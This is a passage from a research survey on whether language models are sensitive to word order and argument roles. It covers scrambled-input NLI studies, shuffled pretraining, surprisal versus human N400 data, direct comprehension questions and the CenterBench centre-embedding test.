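- P_c covers the items that the model originally got right, and gives the average share of reorderings that still get the correct label.
- P_f is the same average for items that the model originally got wrong but gets right under some reordering.

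A strict bag-of-words model would have a P_c of 100% and a P_f of 0%, and its Ω_max would equal its ordinary accuracy. RoBERTa, trained and tested on MNLI, had an accuracy of 90.6%, an Ω_max of 98.7%, a P_c of 70.7% and a P_f of 38.3%.

The 98.7% is poor evidence for bag-of-words behaviour, because a model that picked one of the three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. A strict bag-of-words model would also have stayed at 90.6%, so the increase shows that RoBERTa's answers changed with word order. P_c is better evidence. At 70.7% it is more than twice the chance level, and the models were highly confident in these answers. But scrambling still changed a correct answer 29% of the time. InferSent, an older recurrent network, came closer to a bag of words, with a P_c of 84.2%.

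The models chose the correct label more often when a reordering preserved more pairs of neighbouring words, but even for the reorderings that preserved the fewest, they were correct 66% of the time. The transformers, unlike the older networks, also did better when a word's new neighbours had the parts of speech that usually surround that word in the training data. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the transformers were partly rebuilding the original sentence from what they had learned about which words usually appear near each other.

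Two human specialists did much worse on 200 scrambled pairs, labelling 58% and 38% correctly. The comparison favours RoBERTa because the test used only reorderings that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, but it does show that the correct label was not obvious from the words.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

Both studies gave scrambled sentences to models that had already been pretrained on ordinary text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) scrambled the pretraining text itself. They trained a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa model on books and Wikipedia with the words in every sentence reordered, then fine-tuned it on tasks in normal English. For comparison, they also trained models on text that kept runs of two to four words together, a model without position encodings, and a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency.

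| Pretraining | QQP | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 91.3% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Runs of four words shuffled | 91.4% | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 91.0% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, no position encodings | 87.8% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Words drawn at random | 85.6% | 71.9% | 58.6% |

Shuffling single words lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks scored by accuracy. Its 89.7% on PAWS is the most surprising figure, since PAWS pairs share nearly all their words. The model without position encodings scored 57.2%, about what a model gets by always answering "no", so PAWS requires word order. The shuffled model must have learned to use order mostly during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning data as well, accuracy dropped only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on most other tasks, and PAWS, RTE and CoLA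 seemed to depend on order the most. Part of the PAWS score may also come from the distance between the swapped words, a cue that Yu and Ettinger had pointed out.

The damage from shuffling was much easier to see without fine-tuning. In one test, a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject. The normal model chose correctly 91.2% of the time and the model pretrained on shuffled text 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The shuffled model had therefore learned little English grammar in pretraining, though it could quickly learn to use word order during fine-tuning.

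A test with a trained classifier gave less clear results. Sinha and colleagues trained a parser on the internal vectors of each model. On one dataset, the parser found 80% of the grammatical links between words using the normal model's vectors and 69% using the shuffled model's. But it also found 74% using vectors from a model trained only on randomly drawn words, which cannot have learned any syntax. The parser had probably learned much of the syntax that the test was supposed to find in the models.

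### What the shuffling left in place

Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that the shuffled models had not lost word order completely. They gave the models normal sentences and used a probe to predict which of two words came first. The probe was right about 72% of the time on the shuffled model, which had supposedly never seen a normal sentence, compared with 80% on the normal model.

They traced part of this knowledge to when the shuffling happened. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before this step. If "restaurants" becomes "restaur" and "ants", the two pieces stay adjacent and in order wherever the word ends up. A model can learn from such pieces that neighbouring positions belong together, and apply this to normal sentences. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

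Abdou and colleagues also trained small models on text in which they had shuffled subword pieces instead of whole words. Some position information remained, which they attribute to sentence length. Some words are typical of short sentences, as "thank" is in "thank you", so the words in a sentence help indicate where it ends. To check this, they generated text by drawing words at random. The position information disappeared when all sentences used the same word frequencies and returned when short and long sentences used separate ones.

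The other half of the reply was that GLUE had been too easy. Pretraining on shuffled text often lowered scores much more on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles, even after fine-tuning on normal text. Accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, a loss of more than half the model's margin over guessing. On the reading-comprehension set ReCoRD, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. The average loss over six such tasks was 8.1 points, although scores on two others, COPA and MultiRC, fell by less than 2 points.

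The pronoun puzzles come close to testing reversed arguments. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" is Sid, because the person who explains is the one trying to convince. If the names are swapped, "he" is Mark. Neither name is a more likely explainer, so a model has to use word order to work out who explained the theory. On the Winograd set, a set of such puzzles, the shuffled model scored 62.9%, no better than the model without position encodings. A model can also fail these puzzles because it reasons badly about explaining and convincing, so the score does not measure only whether it got the roles right. But the normal model, which differed only in its pretraining text, scored 73.5%.

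### Two readings of a correct answer

A correct answer on scrambled input can mean that the task doesn't need word order. For example, "thrilling" signals a positive film review wherever it appears. A correct answer can also mean that the model infers the original order from the words. Given "chopped", "chef" and "onion" in any order, a reader can work out that the chef chopped the onion.

The evidence in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) fits both readings. They found that the words of a GLUE sentence can rarely form another sentence with substantially different information. They also built a search procedure that finds the ordering of a bag of words that a language model rates most likely. When the words allow only one sensible sentence, their order adds little information, and a model that uses word order can recover it from the words.

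Neither reading predicts what a model does with a grammatical sentence whose arguments have been swapped. If asked who did the chopping in "onion the chopped chef the", a model that ignores order and a model that restores it will both answer "the chef". Given the intact sentence "The onion chopped the chef", the first model will still answer "the chef". The second has no order to restore, so it may well read the sentence as written and answer "the onion", or it may "correct" the sentence to the more likely version and answer "the chef". A perfect score on the scrambled input is compatible with all of these outcomes. Sinha and colleagues make a related point in their pretraining study, which is that a model that learns to unscramble text can learn only the most likely order, whereas syntax concerns the order that actually occurs.

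A poor score on scrambled input is just as uninformative, because a reader given the words of "The lawyer accused the author" in scrambled order could only guess who accused whom. Random shuffling also rarely produces the sentence with its arguments reversed, since only one of the 60 distinct arrangements of those five words is "The author accused the lawyer".

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) objected in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* that earlier work had mostly used typical sentences, whose words already suggest the roles. Using sentences like the one about the onion, they found that word order strongly affected how the later layers of BERT and GPT-2 represented the nouns.

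### Training models to reject scrambled input

To correct models' confident answers to nonsense, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa in *UnNatural Language Inference* to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. Its Ω_max on MNLI fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal pairs. One would expect a value of about a third if the model gave nearly all scrambled pairs the same label.

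Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, added "invalid" as the answer for scrambled examples and trained the model on equal numbers of normal and scrambled examples. A BERT model trained this way on MNLI flagged 99% of premises with single words shuffled and 95% of those with runs of three words shuffled, while wrongly flagging 1.4% of normal items. It did equally well on ANLI, another inference dataset, which was not used in training.

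The method was less successful on SWAG, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a short scene. Scrambling the first sentence of the scene still made little difference to the answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that a model could choose the right ending for 60% of the items without seeing that sentence, so scrambling it cannot show whether the model is sensitive to word order for those items.

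They also tested their BERT model on HANS, which contains no scrambled sentences. On non-entailed items, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, and from 2.7% to 11.5% where it is a complete phrase or clause of the premise. Accuracy also rose on non-entailed items in the category that includes swapped subjects and objects, but it fell on that category's entailed items, so part of the gain may come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often. One reason not to expect a larger gain is that the training teaches a model to distinguish sentences from non-sentences, and both members of an inverted-argument pair are sentences.

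### Word order in newer models

Shuffling experiments on current kinds of model leave the same ambiguity. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), reasoning models had to extract answers from written chains of reasoning whose words were out of order. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, their accuracy was still 62% to 90%. Shuffling individual tokens, which also broke up the words, reduced the accuracy of two of the models to 1.3% and 3.3%. Replacing the words with random ones also reduced accuracy to almost zero. The models clearly needed the words, but either reading could explain why they did not need them in order.

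Scrambling does change models' internal representations of sentences. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models represent the same set of sentences. The similarity was 0.47 when both models received normal sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases, but 0.22 when one received scrambled versions, about the same as for plain word lists. If the models had represented only which words occurred, scrambling would have left the similarity at 0.47. Scrambling had little effect in the first layer and a larger one in deeper layers.

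Three further studies from 2026 each test a different kind of order.

*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, January 2026) introduced OrderProbe, which directly tests whether models can restore order. It uses 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one conventional order, whereas a scrambled sentence often has several acceptable solutions. A model receives the characters in each of the 23 wrong orders and has to give the right one and explain what the expression means.

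Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, restored 12% to 31% of the scrambled expressions when they answered directly. Writing out their reasoning first helped most of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20% to 62%, although one small Qwen model got worse. People restored 46.5% to 88.6%, depending on the script. In Korean, whose written syllables carry less meaning on their own, the models averaged 5.7%, barely above the roughly 4% expected from random guessing. The models often explained an expression plausibly without being able to put it in order, so they can work out a meaning without first restoring the exact sequence. Kang and colleagues ran these tests between October 2025 and January 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

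**Different orders with the same meaning.** Hindi and Malayalam speakers can move phrases around for emphasis. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (September 2026) used this freedom to test whether models are too sensitive to word order, the opposite of bag-of-words behaviour. They took 1,319 school mathematics problems in each language, grouped the words that belong together, and reordered the groups within each sentence, which should not change the right answer.

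All six models did worse on the reordered problems. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's score in Hindi fell from 84.0% to 73.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 56.6% to 25.4%. A strict bag-of-words model would have scored the same on both versions. Switching sentences between active and passive voice had more uneven effects, from a loss of 0.4 points for a Qwen model to 29.4 points for Llama 3.1, both in Hindi. On multiple-choice science questions in Hindi, reordering lowered the scores of two Gemma models by only 2 to 4 points, perhaps because those questions depend less on tracking who has how many of what.

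The errors support that explanation. The most common was attaching a quantity to the wrong person or thing, which is a failure of binding. The researchers also copied internal activations from a run on the original problem into a run on the reordered one. This restored the correct answer most often when they copied activations at the words that tie quantities to their owners. Some of the reordered problems may have been faulty, since a language model did the grouping. One of the checks for this, a similarity score between the old and new versions, was weak, because even completely random reorderings scored between 87% and 99%. But the error analysis covered Hindi problems that another model had rated as excellent matches to the originals, so faulty problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

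**The regularity of order in a whole language.** Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, asked in March how hard an altered language is to learn. They trained small autoregressive models from scratch on versions of ten European languages. For each sentence length they drew one reordering π and applied it to every sentence of that length. The probability of drawing π was

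P(π) = e^(−θ·d(π)) / Z,

where d(π) is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turning "the robot paints the cat" into "robot the paints cat the" takes two swaps, and a complete reversal takes ten. A large positive θ therefore keeps the normal order, a θ of zero makes all orders equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence.

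They measured learnability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next token. Surprisal was highest around θ = 0 in every language. The rule for each sentence length was fixed, but a model reading from the left cannot determine which rule applies because it has no access to the sentence's length. Languages with freer word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were as a group no more robust than English or French, and vocabulary statistics predicted the differences better. Shuffling pieces of words raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words, which fits Abdou and colleagues' warning about that detail.

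Complete reversal hardly raised surprisal. Unlike reversing the arguments of one sentence, it creates a regular pattern in which the patient comes before the agent in active sentences, and a model can learn this pattern as easily as the usual one. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" remain different sentences in backwards English because their word orders still differ.

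## What models predict after the subject and object are swapped

Surprisal can also test how a model handles a single reversed sentence. In "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served", both arguments come before the verb, so a model that reads from left to right can use them to predict "served". Swapping "customer" and "waitress" gives "which waitress the customer had served", where the same verb describes an unlikely event. A model that keeps track of roles should give "served" a lower probability in the swapped sentence.

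The size of the drop is the difference between two surprisals:

Δ = S(served | which waitress the customer had) − S(served | which customer the waitress had)

Because surprisal is a negative logarithm, Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "served" has a probability of 20% in the normal sentence and 2% in the reversed one, Δ is ln 10, or about 2.3. Δ is zero for a model that is insensitive to word order and for one that relies only on plausibility.

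HANS used nouns that could fill either role, but a surprisal test needs an event in which one noun is more likely to be the subject. If lawyers and authors accuse each other equally often, even a perfect model has a Δ of zero for "accused". To pass, a model must have learned that waitresses usually serve customers and must use word order to identify the subject.

### The early brain response to reversed roles

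Psycholinguists wrote these sentences to study people. They use electrodes on the scalp to measure the N400, a dip in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is unexpected. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) compared the N400 with the surprisal of two recurrent networks and found that surprisal generally predicted it well, but with clear limits.

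*Prediction as memory retrieval* (Chow, Momma and colleagues, 2016) defends the conclusions of the experiments that used the waitress sentences. In those experiments, "served" produced about the same N400 whether the waitress or the customer did the serving. Replacing an argument did change the N400, which was larger for "evicted" in "which realtor the landlord had evicted" than in "which tenant the landlord had evicted."

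A further experiment ruled out bag-of-words behaviour as the reason the swap had no effect. The missing argument appeared elsewhere in the sentence, as it would in "The tenant inquired which realtor the landlord had evicted". The N400 was still larger, even though the sentence contained "tenant", a word associated with eviction. Chow and colleagues therefore proposed a "bag of arguments". Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015) explain in a commentary that, under this mechanism, a reader first identifies the arguments within the clause and then activates verbs associated with them. "Waitress" and "customer" activate "served" whichever of them is the subject, and their roles affect the prediction only later.

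Readers do detect the reversal. About 600 milliseconds after the verb, the reversed sentences produce a larger positive wave, the P600. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, suggest that readers first form a rough version of the sentence, which may be more likely than the actual one, and then correct it. Their model divides a word's surprisal into one part for forming the rough version, which predicts the N400, and another for correcting it to the actual words, which predicts the P600. The model reproduced the P600 for the reversals but produced an N400 effect that people don't show. Li and Futrell chose how deeply the model processes each experiment's sentences by looking at the simulated results, so its successes are weaker evidence than they appear.

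More time also helps people use the roles. *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing* (Lee, 2025) describes a Mandarin experiment in which swapping the roles of "thief" and "cop" increased the N400 to "arrest" only when a phrase meaning "that evening" separated the nouns from the verb. Later studies found the same effect with just a pause. In Lee's own experiments, people had three seconds to complete fragments such as "This is the bee that the girl …". Adults gave a verb that suited the opposite roles about 20% of the time, and about 10% when they had seen pictures of both participants in the event for three seconds before hearing the fragment. Lee concludes that people usually build roles into their expectations, and that most errors arise afterwards, when people encounter a new word with only weak expectations. The bag-of-arguments proposal instead attributes the errors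 to the prediction itself.

### Seven models on the same sentences

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) gave such sentences to three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa. They compared three kinds of change, and *(Un)likely words in context* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2025) lists the human result for each.

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible | Larger N400 in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-arguments | which customer the waitress had served | which waitress the customer had served | No |
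| Replace-argument | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | Yes |
| Change-verb | the hearty meal was devoured | the hearty meal was devouring | No |

The first experiment measured the surprisal effect Δ in each condition. The smallest GPT-2 showed no effect from swapping the arguments. The other six models showed one, but it was smaller than the effect of replacing the arguments. The change-verb condition had the largest effect, whereas in people it has no effect on the N400.

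The large change-verb effect may have little to do with roles. "Devoured" and "devouring" are different words, and a model can prefer one because it occurs more often after "meal was". The swap is a better test of binding because "served" is the same word in both versions, so its general frequency largely cancels out in Δ.

In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's vector for the verb to distinguish plausible from implausible contexts. The probes beat chance on every model, and accuracy rose most in the middle and late layers. A model that ignored word order would have had the same vector for "served" in both contexts, so the probe could not have beaten chance. In the change-verb condition, accuracy was already at its ceiling in the early layers, as expected when the verb's ending reveals the answer.

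In the third experiment, Lee and colleagues looked for an attention head that attends mainly to the subject when the model predicts the verb. In the smallest GPT-2, this head gave the subject an average weight of 0.53 in both normal and swapped sentences, and gave the object 0.18 in normal sentences and 0.19 in swapped ones. In the larger RoBERTa, the subject received 0.68 and 0.70, and the object 0.06 and 0.05. They conclude that the models can distinguish subjects from objects. However, the subject in these sentences is also the noun nearest the verb, so a head that attended to the nearest noun would give similar figures.

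The smallest GPT-2 thus had some information about the reversal in its vectors, but the information did not measurably change how strongly it predicted the verb. (Denning and colleagues likewise found that some attention heads reflect roles much more clearly than a model's overall representation of a sentence.)

Lee and colleagues argue that the models detect implausible verbs by a different mechanism from the one people use in real time. The different patterns across the three conditions support this, but the comparison is uneven because the N400 reflects an early stage of human processing, while surprisal comes from a model's last layer. People also show an N400 effect for swapped arguments if the verb arrives a little later, so a model sensitive to swaps may resemble a person who has had more time before the verb.

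### From BERT to newer models

Allyson Ettinger began this line of research in 2020 with *What BERT Is Not*, which tested BERT's predictions on 44 pairs of the sentences used to test people. *When Men Bite Dogs* (Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz, 2025) reports that BERT could detect reversed roles in this test, but less reliably than people.

Forty-four pairs are too few for fine comparisons. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) used GPT-3 to expand the set to 750 pairs and did the same for a test of negation. The performance of 22 models was 20% to 57% lower on the two expanded sets than on the originals. GPT-3 solved only 24.6% of the role-reversal items it had written. Writing a sentence with sensible roles is evidently a different task from predicting its last word, so a low prediction score doesn't show that a model can't express roles correctly.

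Li and Futrell report GPT-2's average surprisal on the original human test sentences.

| Change to the sentence | Changed | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb's two arguments swap roles | 5.49 | 5.50 | −0.01 |
| Another noun replaces one argument | 5.35 | 4.87 | 0.48 |
| One argument swaps with a noun outside the clause | 5.56 | 5.16 | 0.40 |

On average, GPT-2's predictions changed when the clause contained different arguments but not when the same arguments swapped roles, much like the human N400. These averages have no measure of spread and probably come from the smallest GPT-2, in which Lee and colleagues also found no effect of swapping.

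GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 or 2019. Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz took a similar measurement on a more recent model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adapted to Turkish, and on two Turkish GPT-2 models. Turkish usually puts the verb last, so both arguments again come before it. When sentences like "The dogs bit the man" became "The men bit the dog", Llama 3's surprisal at the verb rose. Neither GPT-2 model showed a reliable rise there, though both did at the word for "by" in reversed passives. The result suggests that newer and larger models are more sensitive to roles. It doesn't show whether they use word order to identify those roles, because Turkish also marks the object with a case ending.

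The 26 Turkish speakers did not slow down reliably at the verb of a reversed sentence. The surprisal of the larger GPT-2 predicted their reading times there, but that of Llama 3, the model more sensitive to the reversal, did not. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) links the better fit of some models to how closely their predictions resemble simple statistics of short word sequences. A model can therefore match human reading times well without being good at working out who did what to whom.

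Llama 3 came out in 2024, and its 8-billion-parameter version is far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The measurement may be hard to repeat on those models because it requires the exact probability a model assigns to a chosen word, which companies often don't make available.

### What a small difference can mean

A small Δ may reflect reasonable uncertainty about the event. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models usually scored possible events higher than impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher, but scored likely events above unlikely ones less consistently when both participants were animate. A boy tutoring a nanny is unusual but possible, so even a model that always identified the roles correctly should show only a modest difference.

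Many other verbs may also fit the context. After "which customer the waitress had", the next word could be "seated", "insulted" or "recognised" as well as "served". If a model gives "served" a probability of 1% there and 0.5% in the reversed sentence, Δ is only 0.69, even when the model unambiguously represents which noun is the subject.

Researchers can compare a model's predictions with people's cloze probabilities, the share of people who complete a fragment with a given word, to tell uncertainty from insensitivity to word order. Li and Futrell note that cloze probabilities for the waitress sentences differ greatly between the normal and reversed versions, so uncertainty about the event can't justify GPT-2's surprisal difference of −0.01. GPT-2 may still have lacked knowledge of who usually serves whom. Its average surprisal of 5.50 corresponds, with natural logarithms, to a typical probability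 of about 0.4%, so it hardly expected the verb even in the normal sentences. But surprisal could still have differed between the two versions, since replacing an argument raised it by 0.48.

Li and Futrell also calculated how probable each sentence was relative to a short list of possible corrections. On this measure, surprisal was 2.31 for reversals and 0.60 for controls. GPT-3 had written the corrections, and its knowledge of likely events determined which alternatives were on the list, so the difference does not show that GPT-2 was sensitive to roles. When the only alternative was the matching control sentence, the model no longer reproduced the human P600 for reversals. Li and Futrell attribute this to GPT-2 giving both versions similar probabilities.

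A large Δ can also be misleading. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) separates several influences on surprisal, including how often words occur together and how odd the described situation is. Relatedness to the context also affects surprisal, and *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo sometimes gave impossible sentences a higher probability than merely unlikely ones.

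In the waitress sentences, the subject stands just before "had served". A model could give "served" a higher probability after "the waitress had" than after "the customer had" because the phrase is more familiar, without connecting the other noun to the verb. A passive control would expose this shortcut. In "the customer whom the waitress had served", the noun nearest the verb is the server, but in "the waitress by whom the customer was served", it is the person served. A model that tracks roles should give "served" a high probability in both, while one that relies on the nearest noun should do so only in the active version. Asking directly who served whom avoids relying on the prediction of one particular verb, but has its own difficulties.

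## What models answer when asked who did what to whom

A model can answer a direct question in words, but researchers then have to decide which answers count as correct and how well people would do on the same question. Two studies that used the same 40 short questions disagree about both. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) put the questions to seven chatbots and 400 people, and concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave them to more people and newer models, and argue that the first study overestimated people and underestimated the models.

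### Forty questions about kissing, hugging and deceiving

The questions use common verbs and three or five first names. After "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the model is asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is yes, which requires reading the passive correctly. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the model is asked whether Molly was kissed, and the correct answer is no. Half the answers are yes and half are no. The names don't make either answer more plausible, but Dentella and colleagues did not build the set from pairs with inverted arguments, so it can't be scored by pair.

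Each model answered every question six times, three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use one word. ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time, and Llama 2 and Falcon 66%. Across all seven models, accuracy was not reliably above 50%. Answers also varied when a question was repeated. Bard gave the same answer all three times for only 66% of questions, and Falcon, the most consistent model, did so for 83%.

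People answered correctly about 90% of the time. Leivada (2024), one of the researchers, describes them as performing "at ceiling" in a summary titled *Does your favorite Large Language Model really grasp what you ask it?*, though only 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes.

Bard scored below 50%, which would suggest that it reversed the roles if it had to pick one of two answers. But a chatbot can also score this low by often declining to choose. When told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, for example, Gemini replied that it was impossible to say whether Franck was read to, and Dentella and colleagues counted this as wrong.

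### What the reply disputes

Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to 120 new participants. Those who could see the statement and the question together were right 85.2% of the time. Those who saw the question only after the statement had disappeared were right 73.0% of the time, worse than Falcon and GPT-4. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the second figure because people usually hear or read a sentence only once. But a model has the whole text available while it answers, so the first figure seems the fairer comparison. By that measure, people still beat all the chatbots in the original study.

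The two groups also disagree about why the original participants did better than the new ones. Rakshit and colleagues say the original score included two very easy attention checks, such as asking whether a red door is red. Dentella and colleagues say they left these out. This disagreement hardly matters, because the checks were about 5% of the trials, and removing them would lower a score of 90% only to about 89.5%.

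The objections to the model scores are stronger. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge the chatbots' 840 longer replies. For 191 replies marked wrong and 54 marked right, at least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original marking. One reply marked wrong was that Molly had laughed at Andrew, which matched the text exactly. These corrections would raise the models' average on the longer replies by about 16 percentage points. For another 38% of the replies, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed either way, so even a careful score for this part of the test is uncertain.

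Another problem is that 40% of the questions concern kissing, hugging or greeting. Kim and colleagues removed "kiss" from their test in 2018 because kissing is so often mutual. A model that answers that Molly was kissed may have swapped the agent and the patient, or it may have parsed the sentence correctly and inferred that Donna kissed her back. In all three sets of human data, people made more errors on these verbs. Bard and Gemini did too. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some readers would take "kiss" as mutual, but still count the answer as an error.

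Rakshit and colleagues then compared the probabilities that Llama 2, one of the original seven models, gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word after each question. The correct word was more probable for all 40 questions. A general preference for "yes" can't explain this, since half the correct answers are "no". The model's written answers, which are what a user sees, were still often wrong. But it is hard to see how the model could favour the correct answer every time without some mechanism for combining grammar and meaning. Dentella and colleagues had explained the errors by the lack of such a mechanism, which they called a "compositional operator".

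In December 2025, o1-mini and GPT-5, which reason before they answer, answered every question correctly in writing. The conclusion that language models in general can't do this task is therefore out of date. The two sides still disagree about whether a model's probabilities are evidence of comprehension, and whether changing an answer when asked again is a fault. Rakshit and colleagues think it may not be, because repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong.

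### CenterBench

First names keep world knowledge out of the test. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) instead puts world knowledge in conflict with grammar. Its test, CenterBench, uses centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". A sentence of depth n has n embedded clauses. Its n + 1 nouns come first and its n + 1 verbs follow in reverse order, so the last noun goes with the first verb.

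The test has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth from one to six, or 360 in all. Each noun comes with six questions. The number of nouns per sentence rises with depth from two to seven, so each half has 30 × 6 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) = 4,860 questions, and the whole test has 9,720.

A plausible sentence of depth two is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". The truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. Its implausible counterpart is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". The train pedaled past the airplane, the airplane whistled at the bicycle, and the bicycle taxied. A program makes implausible sentences by giving each noun a verb that belongs to the next noun in the list, and the last noun a verb that belongs to the first. A model that matched verbs to their usual subjects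 would wrongly answer that the bicycle pedaled, the train whistled and the airplane taxied.

The easy questions ask what a given participant did and who acted on it. The medium ones ask how many participants there are and what "the entity that was hit" did. The hard ones ask which events led to an action and what followed from it.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, then tested DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Claude and Gemini with their thinking modes on. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from around 80% at depth one to between 24% and 52% at depth six. Accuracy was similar on plausible and implausible sentences up to depth two, but the gap then grew to just over 9 percentage points at depth six, averaged over all questions and all three models. The gap was much larger on the easy questions, for example in Claude's scores.

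| Depth | Plausible | Implausible | Gap | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 3.8 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 93.4% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 17.2 | 97.9% | 93.4% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 34.0 | 97.4% | 93.4% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 32.9 | 99.5% | 93.1% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 37.9 | 94.6% | 91.9% | 2.7 |

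The study's best-known figure is a median gap across all depths of 26.8 points for Claude, compared with 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. Madhusudan and colleagues describe it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each depth and type of question. This is hard to reconcile with their tables, where Claude's average gap on medium and hard questions never exceeds 9 points and is sometimes negative. The figure may be the difference between the median scores on the two halves of the test. Claude's scores on the easy questions give a clearer measure of the effect.

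The size of the gap also depends on the question. Across the three models without reasoning, accuracy on what a participant did was 78.8% for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. For questions about "the entity that was hit", the gap was only 1.8 points. This may be because a model can answer these questions without working out which noun is involved. The verbs come in reverse order, so the thing that was hit always performs the next verb in the sentence. On questions about the consequence of a participant's involvement, the models scored 20.4% on implausible sentences and 14.8% on plausible ones. Both scores may be low because the question is so vague.

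Part of the gap may come from the materials. The plausible and implausible sentences have the same structure but mostly different words, and the implausible ones contain many awkward verbs such as "lane-split past" and "blared the siren at". When several of these appear in a row, it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that breaking up familiar word combinations is part of what makes a sentence implausible, which justifies the unfamiliar combinations but not the extra prepositions. The only hand correction of the automatic scoring they describe is for the plausible half, where about 1% of the marks were wrong.

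### What reasoning changes

On the easy questions, reasoning nearly closed the gap between Claude's scores on plausible and implausible sentences. It helped the other two models less evenly. At depth six, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 89.5% on plausible sentences and 68.8% on implausible ones.

The written reasoning shows some of the errors being made. In one sentence a bicycle orbits an ambulance, and the ambulance cycles around a train. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around" instead of "orbited". In another, a police officer photographs a teacher, who reads a mailman his rights. Asked who read the mailman his rights, Gemini gave no answer. Its reasoning had already assigned the reading of rights to the police officer and the lecturing to the teacher, as one would expect of those professions, and that mistake left the question without an answer. Madhusudan and colleagues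 instead call the response a refusal to report something implausible.

Some of the recorded errors are debatable. For "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case", the expected number of entities is three. All the reasoning models answered four because they also counted the case.

The human comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. Twenty-four volunteers each answered six questions about one sentence, so three people saw each of the eight sentences. On plausible sentences, their accuracy was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths one to four. On implausible sentences, it was higher at depth three and lower at depths two and four. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to grammar when meaning doesn't help. But each figure comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so the differences could just as well reflect the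 particular sentences used.

### People and GPT-5 on difficult sentences

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) collected far more human data in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They compared 31 models with people on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Participants saw each sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer a single question. Late answers counted as wrong.

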